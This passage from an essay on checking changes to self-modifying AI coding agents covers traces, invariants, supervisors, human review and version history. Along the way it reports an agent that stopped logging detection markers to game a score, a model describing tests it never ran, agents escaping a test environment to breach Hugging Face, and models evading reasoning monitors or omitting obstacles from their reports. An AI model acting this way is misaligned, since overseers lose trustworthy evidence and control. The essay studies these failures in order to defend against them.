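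In one task, Kimi-K3 wrote a program to read uploaded YAML files, along with 33 checks of its own. The program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used a default YAML reader that let the uploaded file choose which kinds of object to create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe reader. A scanner could easily have a rule against the unsafe reader.

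Other weaknesses are harder to describe in a rule. The models' code was both working and secure in 34.3 per cent of attempts at tasks about memory errors, which a local check can usually prevent. The figure was 18.3 per cent for tasks about access control and 0.7 per cent for tasks about exposing private information. Secure solutions to these last two depend on who may do what and which data to withhold, which the instructions didn't specify. Static analysers miss most flaws in logic, authentication and configuration, according to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. Scanners are therefore likely to help little with some of the weaknesses that agents handle worst.

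Adding a one-sentence request for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent. Two other models gained about 16 points each, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The request hardly helped with private information, perhaps because it still didn't identify which data was private.

Wu and colleagues attacked the running programs instead of scanning the code because static analysers match patterns rather than behaviour. Many of the tests they took from an earlier collection also inspected the program's text, and a solution could sometimes pass them just by adding certain comments. They rewrote these tests and confirmed that vulnerable code failed the new versions even with the correct fix pasted in as comments.

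### Faults in core code that have no rule

A general scanner's rules have to apply to thousands of unrelated programs, but many serious faults in an agent's core code are faults only because of what that agent is supposed to do.

Suppose the core code asks the user for permission if a command deletes files or affects anything outside the project folder. If a change replaces "or" with "and", the agent can delete the whole project without asking. The new condition is ordinary code, and the scanner has no information about when the agent should ask. Another change might delete the line that logs each command, so people would lack evidence they need to investigate a later failure. That deletion leaves no suspicious code for the scanner to match. A third change might replace the prompt "run the tests before submitting" with "run the tests if there is time". Some scanners search text for passwords,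 but they have no rule for whether an instruction is sensible.

Zhou and colleagues warn that a candidate may score better because it alters logging, validation or access to the tasks. They cite an audit that found tampering with core code in several self-improving systems. Some of these edits persisted in the ancestry of the agent that a system selected as best.

The agent's users can write rules for Semgrep or CodeQL. One rule might require a call to the permission function before every shell command, and another might flag any function that runs a command without logging it. These rules would catch a deleted check or log line, but the first would still accept the change from "or" to "and", because the call is still there. Users have to anticipate each fault and keep the rules where the agent can't edit them. Researchers have also begun to study exposures in coding agents' configuration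 files, as in *Scanning the Harness* (2026).

The scanner reports nothing about the guessing edit tool, because the tool only compares two strings, ignoring spaces, and writes text to a file, and no standard rule treats choosing the wrong line as a weakness. A cautious data-flow rule might flag the write, because the model supplies both the file name and the new text. But it would flag the original strict tool for the same reason, so we would learn nothing about the change by comparing the two reports.

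## Execution traces and logs

A test shows whether a run passed. A trace, the record of what a program or agent did while running, also shows the steps taken, their order, and their inputs and results.

Suppose the agent adopts the guessing edit tool and then works on the timeout task, in a project whose tests take two minutes. The task fails, and the trace contains these steps:

1. The model asks the edit tool to replace `timeout=30` with `timeout=300`.
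2. The tool reports success.
3. The agent runs the tests, which stop after 30 seconds.
4. The agent rewrites part of the test runner.
5. The agent runs the tests again, and they stop after 30 seconds.

Steps 2 and 3 are inconsistent, which suggests that something went wrong with the edit and that step 4 was wasted effort. A reader couldn't infer either from the verdict "failed" alone. But step 2 contains only the tool's report of the edit, and the trace doesn't show which line changed because nobody designed the log to include it.

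### From a failed run to the core code

Repairing an agent from a trace requires linking what happened in the run to the file that has to change. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this called HarnessFix. Its worked example comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, where an agent had to request a payment. The agent read documentation that listed the other person's email address as a required field, then left the address out of its request. The app rejected the request, but the core code discarded the error and reported success. The rule for ending a task counted that report as progress and let the agent declare the task complete, although no payment request existed.

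HarnessFix uses language models to work from such a failure to a repair:

1. It divides the trace into steps and labels each one with its purpose, its status and its visible effect on files or apps. The payment step has the status "success" and no effect.
2. It links the steps. A data-flow link shows which earlier text a later request drew on, and a control-flow link shows which rule in the core code led from one step to the next.
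3. It connects each step and link to the code, prompt or setting that produced it.
4. It works backwards from the last step, lists every plausible suspect, and then examines each one to choose the steps responsible.
5. It merges diagnoses from different runs that point to the same flaw, since a single failure may be an accident.
6. It writes a specification that lists which files the repair may change and which it may not, such as task data and test labels, and then drafts the repair.
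7. It tries the repair on separate tasks, and accepts it only if the repair achieves the intended improvement without breaking too many tasks that the agent used to solve.

The AppWorld repair had to make the app's errors visible and require evidence of a real effect, such as a payment record, before the agent could finish.

Chen and colleagues tested the diagnoses against human labels for 80 failed runs from four benchmarks. The table shows how often HarnessFix's diagnoses matched those labels with different amounts of this structure.

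| Evidence available | Found the responsible step | Found the place in the core code |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| With data-flow links | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| With data-flow and control-flow links | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| With all links and labels | 85.0% | 81.3% |

When diagnosing from a raw trace, GPT-5 mini chose the wrong step almost half the time. With the full method, it still chose the wrong step in about 12 of the 80 runs. A stronger model might need less help.

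HarnessFix's repairs raised GPT-5 mini's success rate by 6.3 to 18.4 percentage points, on test sets of 34 to 100 tasks. The largest gain was on GAIA, a set of research questions, where the rate rose from 43.3 to 61.7 per cent. The rate reached only 51.1 per cent when summaries of the raw traces replaced the diagnosis, and 55.6 per cent when HarnessFix skipped the final acceptance check. Traces helped locate the faults, but checking whether a repair helped still required running other tasks. The GAIA repairs, unchanged, also raised the success rates of four other models by 5.5 to 9.5 points, so they weren't merely compensating for GPT-5 mini's weaknesses.

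### Credit for individual steps

Many agents learn from their traces by keeping what successful runs did and avoiding what failed runs did. They then have to work out how much each step contributed to the outcome, a problem known as credit assignment. The easiest solution is to give every step in a run the same credit, based on the run's final outcome. According to *My FAULT* (2026), the training method GRPO does this.

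Successful runs contain useless steps, however. In a case from *TrajEvolve* (2026), a simulated household agent had to put a clean knife on a side table. It first went to two unrelated drawers and opened them, which took four steps, and then completed the task. All four actions were valid and the run succeeded, so the outcome alone would mark them as good. The researchers instead removed steps and replayed the run. If *R* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a simple version of this test gives step *t* the credit

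*c*ₜ = *R*(whole run) − *R*(run without step *t*).

The trips to the drawers score 1 − 1 = 0, while a necessary step scores 1 − 0 = 1. The formula can score steps too low when two of them do the same job. If an agent saves a file twice, either save could be removed on its own, so both score 0, even though the task needs one of them.

*InT* (2026), a study of mathematical and other reasoning, found that failed attempts often begin correctly and may contain many correct steps before the first mistake. *TRIAGE* (2026) gives the example of an agent that heats the right object and then puts it in the wrong place. Labelling every step as a failure because the run failed would teach the agent not to heat the object. Similarly, an agent might correctly trace a fault in its core code to its edit tool and then write a bad repair. Labelling by outcome would count the failure against the diagnosis as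 well as the repair.

The replay test is little use on failed runs, because they usually still fail when one step is removed. TrajEvolve trains a model on labels from successful runs and uses it to find the first error in failed ones. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) estimates the probability that each step made progress. In groups where all eight attempts at a task failed, the steps where the agent went somewhere new or opened or handled an object were a fifth of all steps, but nearly all of the top tenth by estimated credit.

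These estimates can be wrong too. *TRIAGE* acknowledges that its hand-labelled sample couldn't measure whether its model judge recognises decisive progress in failed runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) criticises simple rules that move the blame to earlier steps without checking which of them the later steps depend on. The instructions in *DRACO* (2026) define a relevant step as one whose removal or alteration would have changed the outcome, but they ask a model to identify it and require at least one step for every verdict, so the model must name one even when the trace doesn't reveal it.

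Most of this research is about training a model's weights, but an agent can introduce the same errors into its core code when it turns its traces into rules. If a project's tests never depend on the timeout, a run with the misplaced edit will pass, and labelling by outcome will mark that edit as good. Zhou and colleagues warn that labelling every step with the final result preserves both kinds of error.

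### Invariants checked during a run

A program can also check a trace while the agent is still working. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every run, and a trace makes it possible to state conditions that involve several steps. One is the rule mentioned earlier, that an agent must test its latest edits before it submits:

for every submission at step *s*, there is a test run at some step *t* < *s*,
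with no edit between *t* and *s*.

This rule depends on the order of earlier steps, so checking only the latest step can't enforce it. If the program checks the rule before the submission, it can prevent a violation instead of just recording it.

An invariant works best when it refers to an action's effects, since a status message may be wrong. The AppWorld agent satisfied the rule "finish only after a successful step" without requesting any payment, but it would have violated the rule "finish only after the payment record exists".

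While preparing Ouroboros for a computer-use benchmark, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that resetting a virtual machine sometimes gave it a new network address. The agent kept the old address, so agents working in parallel could operate the wrong machine. Studying this failure led to the invariant that the address must be republished and verified after every reset, which stopped the errors they had observed.

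A check that never raises an alarm may be looking for a fault that no longer occurs, or it may have stopped working. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend recording the circumstances in which each check or repair takes effect, as well as the task results.

### Running two versions on the same work

Before adopting a change, developers can give the old and new versions the same live work. The old version's actions take effect, while the new version works on a copy and its actions are only recorded. This gives the new version realistic inputs without a test author having to invent them.

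The comparison is easy for an edit tool. Suppose the agent requests 2,000 edits in a week, and the strict tool refuses 200 of them because it finds no exact match. The guessing tool makes the same edits as the strict one in the other 1,800 cases. If it finds a rough match for 190 of the 200, only those 190 need inspecting. A person reading them could spot a misplaced timeout even if nobody had thought of near-identical lines beforehand.

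Whole agents are harder to compare. Once the new version takes a different action, it gets a different result, and the two traces no longer correspond step by step. Each version needs its own copy of the project, and the new one must not send real emails or payments. A model's choices also vary from run to run, so developers should run the old version several times and compare those traces to see how much difference to expect by chance.

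Another option is to check a recording of the agent's work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment in which the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay shows that the new system can detect this incident, which OpenAI already knew about, but not how often it raises false alarms.

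Replaying logs works well for testing a monitor, because a monitor reads the activity without affecting it. It works much less well for testing a new agent loop, because the recorded results followed from the old loop's actions.

### When the agent writes its own log

In most agents, the core code writes the trace, so a change to that code can also alter the evidence used to judge it. This often happens by accident. Chen and colleagues studied about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agents and found that logging and tracing faults were among the three most common kinds of fault.

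An appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes a case in which altering the log raised an agent's score. Zhang and colleagues used their search to reduce "hallucinated" tool use. When the context became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one example, it described six passing tests it had never run.

To detect imitated tool calls, the core code put special markers in the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the detector from the agents and told them not to change the markers. They scored each agent on three tasks, with a maximum score of 2.0.

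Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 without gaming the measure. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool results from the model's text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, because it had stopped logging the markers that the detector looked for, and the underlying problem remained.

The change looked like ordinary tidying because it replaced the markers with a more structured format. A reviewer could easily approve it, and the traces would then look better than before. Hiding the detector reduced such gaming, according to Zhang and colleagues, but didn't prevent it.

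It is safer for a supervisor, a separate program that the agent can't edit, to record the run. If the supervisor starts every process, its list of processes will show if no tests ran, regardless of what the model writes or how the core code formats its log. Razzhigaev and colleagues keep the program that launches and stops Ouroboros separate from the code the agent can change. Their benchmark launchers list the planned run in advance and record every attempt, including skipped and timed-out ones, in an append-only ledger. Commands run on the host machine also produce verification receipts, each tied to a specific revision of the code.

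A supervisor can record only what passes through it, such as commands, file changes and requests to the model. It can't record why the edit tool changed one line rather than another, so developers still need the core code's own log to find faults. If that log contradicts the supervisor's record, at least the logging is faulty.

### What an audit can find

Reading traces after a benchmark run can reveal successes that the agent didn't earn. Ouroboros attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 five times and passed 387 of the 445 attempts. Razzhigaev and colleagues audited the traces and found that one of the successful attempts had used an unintended shortcut, the prepared web folder described earlier. They asked the benchmark's maintainers to count it as a failure, which lowered the score from 86.97 to 86.74 per cent. According to the audit, no other attempt had opened the tests,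 the reward files or the reference solutions.

The correction mattered much more on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its task names identify the code change that fixed the original problem, and both Ouroboros and its competitor Codex sometimes found that solution through web searches or version history. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed every task on which either agent had done so, which reversed the interpretation of the original gap between the two. On the remaining 655 tasks, Ouroboros solved 58.2 per cent and Codex 59.4 per cent, a difference that is not statistically significant.

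The agent's developers conducted both audits and have an interest in the result, but they published the traces so others can check them. Auditors are also most likely to find the kinds of shortcut they are looking for.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This chain of thought is another kind of trace, and it can show what the model took to be true at each step. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that his investigation of the Hugging Face break-in would have been much harder without it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that a 2025 paper, whose co-authors included several OpenAI researchers, called this way of monitoring agents valuable but "fragile".

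The value of a model's written reasoning depends on whether the model can shape it to mislead a reader. In March 2026 that seemed unlikely. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking altered its reasoning as instructed in only 0.3 per cent of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

By September, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, explains that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information when it misbehaves. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5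 Thinking. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning and only called tools.

These figures measure what a model can do when told to, not what it usually does. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

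The trend has continued. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's documentation for newer models, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Both GPT-6.2 models are also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work, so an agent's summary of a trace is a poor substitute for the trace.

A shortcut in the model's reasoning is a strong reason to reject a change, but finding none is weak evidence in the change's favour. Even honest reasoning leaves out what the model doesn't know. In the timeout task, the edit tool reported success, so the model would write that it had raised the test timeout.

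### The trace of the guessing edit tool

After the change, the refusals that the strict tool used to log almost disappear, though ambiguous requests still arrive. Zhou and colleagues point out that an error may vanish because a repair worked or because the changed core code no longer reaches the situation that produced it. Here the tool no longer reaches the point where it would refuse, so fewer logged refusals don't show an improvement.

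The wrong edits are visible only if the log includes a full diff of each edit. A program can then flag inexact matches, as the edit checker described earlier would. The log will also show that the misplaced edit changed the timeout for ordinary commands, but someone has to know which timeout the user meant to recognise this as a mistake.

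## User constraints and human review

The code doesn't show which of the two timeouts the user meant to change. The program is equally well-formed whether its tests stop after 30 seconds or five minutes. The right limit depends on how long the user's tests take and how long the user is willing to wait. People have to supply this information, because they know what the code is for. Yet only 5 of the 108 methods that Zhou and colleagues surveyed use people's judgements directly.

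### Goals, constraints, permissions and preferences

Goals, constraints, permissions and preferences each need a different kind of check. A goal is a result the agent should bring about, and a constraint is something that must never happen while the agent pursues that result. A permission sets out which files, commands and accounts the agent may use. A preference ranks acceptable results.

| | In the timeout task | How to check it |
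|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tests can run for five minutes | Run a test that takes four minutes and see whether it finishes |
| Constraint | An edit changes only the passage named | Compare the file before and after every edit |
| Permission | The agent may write only in the project folder | Run the agent under an account that can't write anywhere else |
| Preference | A refused edit is better than a misplaced one | Set an exchange rate between the two and count both |

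One successful run is enough to show that the agent has reached this goal. But the constraint covers every edit the tool makes, so a single violation breaks it, and no number of compliant edits proves that it will hold. Without a proof, a program outside the agent has to check each edit as it happens.

That program needs a record of what the user named. Suppose the ordinary timeout is on line 12 and the test timeout is on line 48. Let *N* be the set of lines that the request covers and *D* the set of lines that the edit changed. The constraint is then

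*D* ⊆ *N*.

Here *N* = {48} and *D* = {12}, so the edit fails. The string `timeout=30` can't determine *N* because it matches both lines once spaces are ignored. The request must also include a detail such as a line number or the name of the surrounding routine. If the model supplies *N*, the check can detect that the tool picked the wrong line, but not that the model misread the user.

This constraint makes the guessing tool's change to line 12 a fault, because its user wants all other lines left alone. The same change would be right for a tool meant to update a setting wherever it occurs. The tolerant tool that accepts only a unique match does not violate the constraint.

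The operating system can enforce a permission without the agent's cooperation if the permission is set up properly. In early runs of Ouroboros on the GAIA benchmark, the agent inherited its operator's home directory, so a retried task could leave files on the operator's real desktop. Razzhigaev and colleagues later gave each run its own folder, but they acknowledge that complete isolation needs a stronger barrier than file path conventions. Permissions wouldn't have helped with the timeout, since the agent was allowed to edit that file.

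Preferences are harder to check because they involve trade-offs, but some can be reduced to a number. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the guessing tool rescued 30 and spoiled 5. If a user minds one spoiled task as much as *r* tasks that the agent fails openly, the change is worthwhile when 30 > 5*r*, or *r* < 6. For someone who loses a minute to a refused edit and a day to a silent wrong one, *r* is far above 6. A benchmark that counts every task equally sets *r* to 1, regardless of the user's preference.

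Confusing constraints with preferences causes errors. If breaking a constraint only lowers the agent's score, the constraint has become a preference, and the agent may break it whenever the gain elsewhere is large enough. Enforcing a preference for small changes as a hard limit would block a large repair that the agent needs.

### How constraints fail

Constraints are always incomplete. Someone who asks for a longer test timeout won't think to forbid the agent from deleting the slow tests, though deleting them would also stop the timeouts. A rule about the edit tool doesn't cover a shell command that rewrites the same file. People tend to add rules after something goes wrong, so a list of constraints covers past failures better than new ones.

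Constraints can also conflict. Suppose a test in the project requires a 30-second timeout, and the user has told the agent never to edit a test or submit work that fails one. The agent then can't raise the timeout without breaking a rule. Either somebody ranks the rules beforehand or the agent needs a way to stop and ask. In *ImpossibleBench*, letting GPT-5 stop and ask sharply reduced its gaming of contradictory tests.

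Many constraints are only sentences in a prompt. They work only if the context routine includes them and the model interprets them as the user intended and follows them. The model may not follow them. Zhang and colleagues told the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents not to change the markers that exposed imitated tool calls, but one agent stopped logging them. A self-improving agent may also be able to edit the constraints themselves. Users therefore shouldn't rely on a prompt alone.

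A constraint can also outlast its reason. A team might forbid commands longer than a minute because of a slow server, then replace the server and forget the rule, which now blocks the five-minute timeout. Existing code can mislead an agent in the same way. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee explained that when a code base mixes old and new patterns, a change should follow the new ones, and that AI can't always tell which those are.

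It helps to store each constraint with its author, its reason and the work it applies to. Zhou and colleagues add that who gives the feedback matters when deciding whether a preference should become a general rule. Only a constraint's author or the agent's operator should be able to retire it, because an agent that could drop any rule it considered obsolete would effectively have no constraints.

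### Finding out what the code should do

A fuller specification could close the gaps, but one detailed enough to settle every case may be as long and as hard to write as the program. The Axon compiler's specification is far shorter than its code, but Axon's task was to translate a small, precisely defined language, and nobody has defined a good context routine that precisely.

A stronger objection is that people often don't know what they want until they work on the code. A programmer who adds tolerant matching to the edit tool has to decide what happens when two passages match. The original request for fewer refusals didn't cover that case, but a programmer who notices it can go back and ask.

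Public software projects show signs of this process. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that the issues and code changes in coding benchmarks came from human collaboration, often long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the problem description, the accepted code and the tests don't always agree. Some of the finished code's behavior may come from the discussion rather than the original description.

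AI tools can speed up this kind of discovery. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, more developers agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss designs less in advance, and interviewees explained that they can quickly build a prototype and try it. But when an agent writes the prototype, it may settle the question of two matches without anyone knowing the question existed. Among respondents who could compare, 49 per cent said that authors are now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26 per cent said this happens less often. One interviewee described asking authors why they had done something a certain way and being told that the AI did it and they had left it like that.

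People can discover requirements by using the software as well as by reading its code. This works when failures are easy to see and do little harm. It is a poor way to learn that an agent must never send a payment twice, so constraints on irreversible actions have to be in place before the agent starts.

### Patches that pass tests but fail review

Two studies compare test results with a human decision about whether to accept the code. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's work passed tests written by the projects' developers 38 per cent of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

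Researchers then read 15 of the agent's patches, including four that had passed every test. None was ready to merge into the project's main code. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one didn't correctly implement the main function. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing patch, about a third of the average time the original developers spent on the tasks. But the reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects, and four patches is a very small sample.

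METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study, in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that others review before merging it.) The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

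They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34 per cent merge rate scores 50. On this scale, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch by mistake as a good human one.

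Some patches were rejected only for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue, even though they had passed the tests. Weak evidence suggested that test scores were rising faster than merge rates, but the difference was no longer significant when the analysis included only models that had led the field on release.

The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches, and suggests that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. But the maintainers applied standards that the tests didn't contain, and that finding should carry over to an adoption gate.

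It is less clear how many of those standards matter for core code that only an agent will read, since an agent might manage without documentation that a human newcomer would need. In its earlier study, METR thinks this somewhat unlikely, because documentation, tests and readable code generally become more useful as a project grows. In any case, people investigating a failure will need to read the core code.

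The 68 per cent figure also suggests that human review can be unreliable, since maintainers would have sent back nearly a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. Some of these rejections may reflect stricter standards or the lack of the projects' usual automatic checks. Still, one reviewer's rejection doesn't show that a patch is faulty, and a gate that relies on a single reviewer will reject some good changes.

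### How much review people can do

Agents now produce code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company met it in ten months. By April 2026, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried a label attributing them to AI, and the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times the early 2025 figure.

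The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. If the median is typical, each reviewer would have had to read about 3.5 times as many lines as before.

Human reviewers didn't keep up. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company moved much of the checking from people, who may know what a change is for, to models that may share the author's mistakes.

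He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly collapsed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. A silent approval can also come from a careful reader who found nothing wrong. But the revert and bug-fix measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet, and the researchers had no data on incidents or on how easy the code is to maintain. The results suggest that a company can cut human review considerably without obvious short-term harm, but they don't show that the unreviewed changes do what their users want.

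In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47 per cent of reviewers who could compare said they review less thoroughly than they want to more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19 per cent said less often. Forty per cent said they see subtly incorrect code more often, and 26 per cent said less often. More than half felt more drained by review than before. One interviewee remembered a change that fixed the reported problem but would have broken the way almost everyone views mail, which the team realised only after the code had gone in.

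These are self-reports with a 9 per cent response rate, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. They don't measure how many defects reviewers miss. But the problem extends beyond one company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also reports that most reviewers in its survey faced more pull requests and low-effort AI submissions from newcomers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of public repositories in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review.

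Adding AI reviewers doesn't clearly help human reviewers keep up. Newman and colleagues found that people who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because heavy workloads lead people to adopt it. Most respondents did say it made their reviews better and faster. Developers also reported shifting their attention to design and intent (71 per cent agreed and 14 per cent disagreed). This is a sensible use of scarce time, because a compiler or scanner can't check either one. For core code, people would first read changes to constraints, permissions and the rules for ending a task, and leave formatting to tools. However, the guessing edit tool looks like a low-level detail, so a reviewer who reads only for design could easily approve it.

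### Who decides in the Hope deployment

When many people use the same agent, somebody has to decide whose wishes count. Hope is a running copy of Ouroboros that has changed its own code since February 2026 while talking to the public by web chat, voice, email and four other channels. By 6 August, after 161 days, it had dealt with about 3,600 people and 222,474 public messages.

Razzhigaev and colleagues divide authority among the public, the agent Hope and its operator. Members of the public can criticise Hope, report faults and propose features, but only as advice. Hope decides which suggestions identify a real problem and which changes to pursue, and each change is reviewed before it takes effect. The operator has a separate, authenticated channel for assigning tasks, choosing models, setting the budget and stopping the agent. The spending limit is outside the agent, which can't raise it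 with its ordinary tools. When the operator types `/panic`, the supervisor program reads the command before the agent does and ends all the agent's processes.

People complained that Hope occasionally sent the same message twice. Hope traced this to a path in its code that could resend a message, and added a check to its public output that blocks exact duplicates. Without reading any code, users had supplied a constraint that apparently nobody had thought to enforce. The check may need revising, since it would presumably miss a repeat with slightly different wording and could block a repeat that someone had asked for.

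There are good reasons to let the agent choose which changes to make. Thousands of strangers will make conflicting requests, and some will try to make the agent less safe, so treating their messages as orders would give anyone control of the core code. A person could sort the requests instead, but Hope's records contain 1,085 self-modification commits, or nearly seven a day. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take more than 23 hours a week, not counting the time needed to read suggestions that weren't adopted.

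The agent can also find faults that users can't see. Hope's reviews of its own code kept stopping because a model seemed to be unavailable. Hope found that the reviews actually stopped because they included more text than the model's context could hold, and it replaced the routine that selected the text. Letting the agent choose what to work on is also less dangerous than letting it choose which changes to adopt, because a poor choice of task mostly wastes effort as long as something else can reject the resulting change.

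The main objection is that an agent's blind spots also affect which complaints it believes. Suppose a user tells an agent with the guessing edit tool that an ordinary command has hung for five minutes. The agent checks its record, finds that every edit succeeded and dismisses the complaint. Tests that might catch a bad change can't catch this mistake, because dismissing the complaint produces no change to test. An agent that picks its own projects could also drift towards ones that extend its autonomy, a risk that Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge.

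The operator's powers don't solve this problem, because neither a spending limit nor a stop command helps anyone notice a mistake. A spending limit caps what a mistake can cost, which matters for an agent that spent $110,600 on models in 161 days, and a stop command ends the damage once someone has noticed it. Hope never resisted a shutdown in any recorded episode, but the record covers only one deployment, with no comparison group. Hope's developers chose which cases to describe and don't report how many valid complaints it turned down.

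A better division would separate users' suggestions from their reports of violations. Suggestions about goals and preferences can stay advisory, since the agent has to weigh them against each other anyway. A report that the agent has broken a constraint or exceeded a permission should go to the operator with the supervisor's log, whether or not the agent agrees. These reports should be much rarer than suggestions, and a person can check many of them by comparing a file before and after an edit.

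## Version history and past failures

When an agent breaks a user's constraint soon after a change to its core code, someone can check whether the previous version would have broken it too. Most software projects keep every earlier version of their code in a system such as Git. Each commit records what changed, when, and under whose name, usually with a short message explaining why. An adoption gate can use this history to compare a candidate with its predecessor, find out why a puzzling piece of code exists, reproduce past failures, and restore an earlier version.

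### The previous version as an oracle

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for differences in their outputs. Csmith's users compared unrelated compilers this way, but the two programs can also be the old and new versions of an edit tool. Nobody has to write expected outputs, because the old version supplies them. Any difference is suspicious if a change should only make the code faster or tidier, but if the change should alter behaviour, some differences are intended and the comparison doesn't show which ones.

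| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | No difference | A difference, caused by a new fault |
| Old version wrong | A difference, caused by a repair | A difference only if the two are wrong in different ways |

Comparing the two tools' outputs doesn't separate the useful edits from the misplaced ones among the 190 differences in the earlier example of a week's edits. It also can't reveal faults that were there from the start. If both tools corrupt files with Windows line endings in the same way, their outputs match.

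A gate for whole agents also has to handle results that vary from run to run. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a system in which a fixed model edits its own core code and keeps an edit only if it improves performance without unacceptable regressions on held-out tasks. An overview, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), gives the rule as "zero regression". In one study of a coding agent, two runs of the same version disagreed on 12.3 per cent of tasks. At that rate, in about 96 per cent of comparisons on 50 tasks, an exact copy of an agent would fail at least one task that the original had solved, and a gate that applied "zero regression" literally would reject it.

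A gate can allow for random variation in scores by accepting a score slightly below the predecessor's, as SEAL does. But small losses can then add up. If the allowance is one point and each of 20 changes really lowers performance by one point, the gate may accept them all and leave the agent 20 points worse. Also comparing each candidate with an older, fixed version would reveal the decline.

### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

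Core code can get worse gradually like this in ordinary projects too. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. Every release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, using the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, so any difference between releases came from the core code or from chance.

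The share of tasks solved ranged from 23 to 39 per cent across releases, with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases had the highest score. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Based on the logs, this seems to be because the opening prompt grew by about 8 per cent and newer releases needed 18 per cent more exchanges with the model, each of which resends the whole conversation.

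Some of the variation in scores was probably chance. Differences between repeated runs imply a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points for each release's score. If all 35 releases were equally good, their scores would still typically span about 10 points. They actually spanned 16, so the core code probably did affect quality, but a difference of a few points between two releases is weak evidence that one is better.

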